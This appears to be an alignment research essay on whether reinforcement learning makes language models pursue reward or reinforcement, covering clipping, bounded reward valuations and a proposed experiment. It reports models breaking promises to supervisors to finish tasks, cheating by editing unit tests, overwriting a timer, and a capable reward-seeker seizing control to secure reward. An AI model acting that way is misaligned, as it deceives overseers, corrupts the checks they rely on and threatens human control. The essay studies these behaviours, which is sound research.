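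One good reply to the objection is that a learning rule that does no planning can still produce a network that pursues reward. Suppose a machine has two buttons and only one gives reward. A network without memory learns to press that button and keeps pressing it after the reward moves to the other one. A network that sees its recent rewards can learn to switch after a few unrewarded presses, and once trained it can do this without further changes to its weights. Its behaviour follows the reward, even though the training rule only strengthened actions that had been rewarded.

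Language models are pretrained on text about rewards, graders and training, so a thought such as "this answer will score well" can occur early in reinforcement learning. If the thought precedes rewarded answers, training strengthens it along with the rest of the output.

These replies support the possibility of reward-seeking more than that of reinforcement-seeking. While reward and reinforcement rise together, training doesn't favour thoughts about reinforcement over thoughts about reward, and thoughts about a score are probably more common in the text a model learns from. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (March 2026) judges reward-seekers that care about the current episode more likely than agents that want reward beyond it, because reinforcement learning favours them. That comparison doesn't settle how likely a reinforcement-seeker is. Clipping could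 make training favour reinforcement-seeking only where it often separates reinforcement from reward, and the runs described earlier suggest that this is uncommon in language models.

### What a bounded interest in reward would change

An agent with a bounded valuation of return and an agent that seeks reinforcement would both pass up the jackpot in the gamble when clipping keeps it from adding reinforcement. They would behave differently on an episode that a grader scores but training never uses. The bounded agent would still want a high score, up to its limit. The reinforcement-seeker would have no reason to try unless it thought the episode might be used in training.

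A bounded interest in reward would make some agents easier to bargain with. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Mallen proposes that developers consider giving AIs things like high scores from a grader, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously. He adds that this must not make the AI less useful or substantially raise the risk of more ambitious misalignment. If u levels off at a return of 1, a promise of 1,000 is worth no more to the agent than a dependable 1, so an outsider can't win it over simply by offering more reward.

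Such an agent would still care how reliably it gets the reward. If it already has a 99% chance of reaching its limit, it can improve its prospects only by removing the remaining 1% risk. Redwood Research argues that a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might take control for this reason, because enforcing an outcome can be more reliable than trusting people to provide it, even when the outcome takes few resources to provide. An agent that places a bounded value on reward therefore still has a reason to control the source, even though enormous payoffs no longer attract it.

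A bounded valuation also has a floor, which matters most when an agent is already failing. Suppose u counts every return below −1 as −1, and the agent expects −1 if it does nothing. The agent would then prefer a plan with a 1% chance of +1 and a 99% chance of −1,000, because that plan has a value of −0.98. In the May 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research suggests that short-sighted reward-seekers might make brazen attempts to rescue a failing episode. An agent already at the floor would ignore any further loss from a failed attempt.

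## What tests of trained models show about reward and reinforcement

The gamble's arithmetic shows what an agent would choose if it sought reinforcement, but only experiments can show whether training produces such an agent. The closest experiments so far test for reward-seeking instead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, and measured how the models' behaviour changed.

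### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To make a model believe a claim about its grader, such as that the grader rewards a certain coding style, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning. This method trains the model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers from a world where the claim is true. If the claim were only stated in the prompt, a capable model might disbelieve it, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model can't just copy a described behaviour.

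Early trials with one authority at a time failed. If the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), a model may infer that users like them too and write them to please users. The team solved this by putting two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

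$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

R is how often the feature f appears in the model's output, G is the grader, and D is the opposing authority. The subscripts show which option G and D each prefer. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the authority's.

The opposing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The documents covered comprehensions, the choice of quotation marks and error handling. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens, once.

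### What the models did

The main models tested were four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents, while the gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. But the rise was uneven, and on a set of ordinary programming exercises the estimated probability that the gap had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on the opponent.

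The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool, and it can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and 9% of the time when they described the reverse. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

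The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the unit tests. The models were based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.5. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with the coding-style gaps averaged over the three opponents.

| Comparison | Behaviour | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 16 | 78 |
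| gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that led to cheating | Comprehensions | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after training that led to cheating | Comprehensions | 2 | 15 |

To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributes this to weak training of that version and the original model's existing lean toward graders.

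A later checkpoint might also just remember the documents better, and the late one did mention them more often in its reasoning. The gap still grew when the team kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but this is weak evidence because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on ten of the 14 tests. Chance variation between finetuning runs looks small. Five repeats of one setting on a smaller model ended between 82% and 86%, although they shared over 80% of their documents.

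These results are good evidence that the models act on beliefs about what a grader rewards, though the growth during training comes from a single run. The results don't establish the models' motive. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Their documents describe a grader used in training, where reward and reinforcement normally rise together, so an agent that wanted either would do what the grader rewards. A model that had only learned to treat "success" as whatever the tests accept would do the same.

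In the promise test, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Its default may therefore reflect a belief about graders, or just a strong habit of finishing tasks. The documents vary which behaviour the grader rewards but not the size of the reward, so the study can't show whether any of these models pursues a larger reward more strongly than a smaller one.

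### Does cheating on tests show that reward is the goal?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward may never become an agent's goal. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. When language models began to cheat on coding tests, many readers thought this refuted his objection.

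Turner replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into the program. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. Turner says nearly all observed cases are specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic study that nudged a Claude model step by step toward changing its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

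That figure covers only tampering. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on models that choose actions because they maximise reward, and that a model's written reasoning can't show whether it does this, since "to get higher reward" may just mean "to do well". He also thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

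The broken promises don't meet Turner's definition, since the model breaks them to complete the task. Another example from Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader and returned 4. The team chose this transcript as an illustration, but *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend, in which a model favoured reward hints over direct instructions more strongly as training went on. However, a model might read a hint in its prompt as the real instruction.

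One reader of Turner's essay suggested that models may seem uninterested in maximising reward because coding rewards are mostly pass or fail, and that graded rewards might teach them to maximise. This is a serious gap in the evidence. When rewards are only 1 or 0, a bounded interest in reward looks the same as an unbounded one, so more examples of edited unit tests can't settle the question.

The same reader recalled a case with a graded reward, in which an AI told to minimise a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter replied that this was still specification gaming, because the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. Either way, the case doesn't show that the AI wanted ever more reward, since an agent with a bounded interest in speed would also overwrite the timer as the surest way to reach that bound.

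### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how the clip range, the number of passes or the size of the rewards affects a language model's choice between a sure result and a large uncertain one. The closest work is on simpler agents.

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents with memory, changing only a parameter that sets how the update rule treats risk. Each agent then chose between an option with a certain payoff and a risky one. The agents trained to avoid risk needed a higher average payoff to choose the risky option, and those trained to seek risk chose it at a lower one. The way a training rule treats risk can therefore affect the choices of the trained network. The agent trained with the neutral setting was slightly averse to risk, which the paper attributes to noisy exploration during training.

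*Follow the Winners* (2026) compares rules for training language models on bandits, which are simple tasks with a few options and noisy payoffs. It predicts that GRPO produces models that are neutral about risk, while rules that learn from the best of several samples produce models that favor risk up to a limit. In the tests, models trained with GRPO still chose the best option as the noise grew, but only with a lower learning rate, because the gradients grew too. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would have limited that growth, so this version of GRPO probably omits it. The omission may explain the neutrality, since the division worked against the gamble in the earlier group of four.

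Clipping can also produce behaviour that looks like caution. In *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), PPO with a fixed clip range settled on a worse option in 30% of trials on one bandit task and 20% on another, while the plain policy gradient found the best one. PPO was most likely to get stuck when it started out favouring a poor option. If a language model was already cautious when training began, clipping could preserve that caution even if it was unrelated to reward size.

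### How to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would start from several copies of a small open model. Each task, such as speeding up a program, would offer two methods. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a prize 20% of the time and a reward of −1 otherwise. The size of the prize varies between tasks and is stated in the prompt. The second method has the higher average reward when the prize is above 9.

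The code should keep the baseline at 0 and leave advantages unnormalised, because a learned baseline or GRPO's division by the standard deviation could change which method training favours. Plain gradient descent is safer than Adam, which would shrink the effect of a large prize. The copies should start by choosing each method about half the time.

Training then differs only in how it uses the samples. The table shows what training favours under the clipped objective when the prize is 10 and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, assuming steps small enough for the probability ratio to stop at the bounds.

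| Training | Method favoured | Effect of a larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| One step on each batch | Gamble | Stronger push toward the gamble |
| Many steps on one sample before drawing the next | Sure method | None |
| Many steps on a large batch | Gamble | None |

In the middle row, the probability of gambling falls from 50% to 42% on average in one iteration, in line with the earlier arithmetic. The last row differs because a network that treats all gambles alike moves their ratios together, so wins and losses in the same batch average out. The clipped objective is then highest when the probability of gambling rises from 50% to 60%. Adding passes to an ordinary large-batch run might therefore not make the model more or less risk-averse.

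A copy trained with many unclipped steps would show whether any difference comes from clipping or from reusing samples. The learning rate must also be high enough for clipping to act. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that with very small steps, clipping stays inactive and drops out of the leading-order equations for how the policy changes.

The results could be reported as in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which gives the size of the shift with an interval for each comparison and states whether the model moved toward the sure amount, toward the gamble, or not reliably in either direction. The models in that paper moved in both directions on choices about money, so the experiment needs an untrained copy for reference.

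Even if the trained copies differ as the table predicts, that alone wouldn't show that the model has a goal, because training strengthens the same choices whether the model has picked up a habit or is working out what will be reinforced. The next stage therefore freezes the weights and changes only what the model believes about its training, using documents like those of Højmark and colleagues. One set describes a single unclipped step per batch, and the other describes many clipped steps on each sample. Neither mentions gambles. The table gives the predictions for a prize well above 9.

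| What drives the choice | Stated rule changes from one step to many | Documents lower the gamble's prize below 9 | Training will not use the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit | No change | No change | No change |
| A wish for reward | No change | Switches to the sure method | No change |
| A wish for reinforcement | Switches to the sure method | Switches to the sure method | No reason to prefer either |

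For the prize column, the prompt must leave out the prize so that the model relies on what it learned from the documents. The rule column needs the same protection against inference as the original study. A model told that training favours sure results may conclude that its developers want them, so the documents should describe the developers as having the opposite preference.

A model that doesn't switch might also have failed to work out what the rule implies. A simple check is to ask it directly which method training would reinforce more. A stronger check is to train another copy to seek reinforcement, much as Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one authority, and confirm that it switches. In the discussion of the team's forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a team member expects that invented documents may stop working on more capable models,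 which would make a lack of change even harder to interpret.

If the copies keep making the choices that their own training strengthened, whatever the documents describe, the simplest explanation is that training selected their habits. The clearest evidence that a copy aims at reinforcement would be if it learned to play safe under many clipped steps, then began to gamble after learning that its next training run would take only one. An agent that wants its current behavior to survive into deployment might do the same, so the switch would not show that the copy values reinforcement for its own sake.
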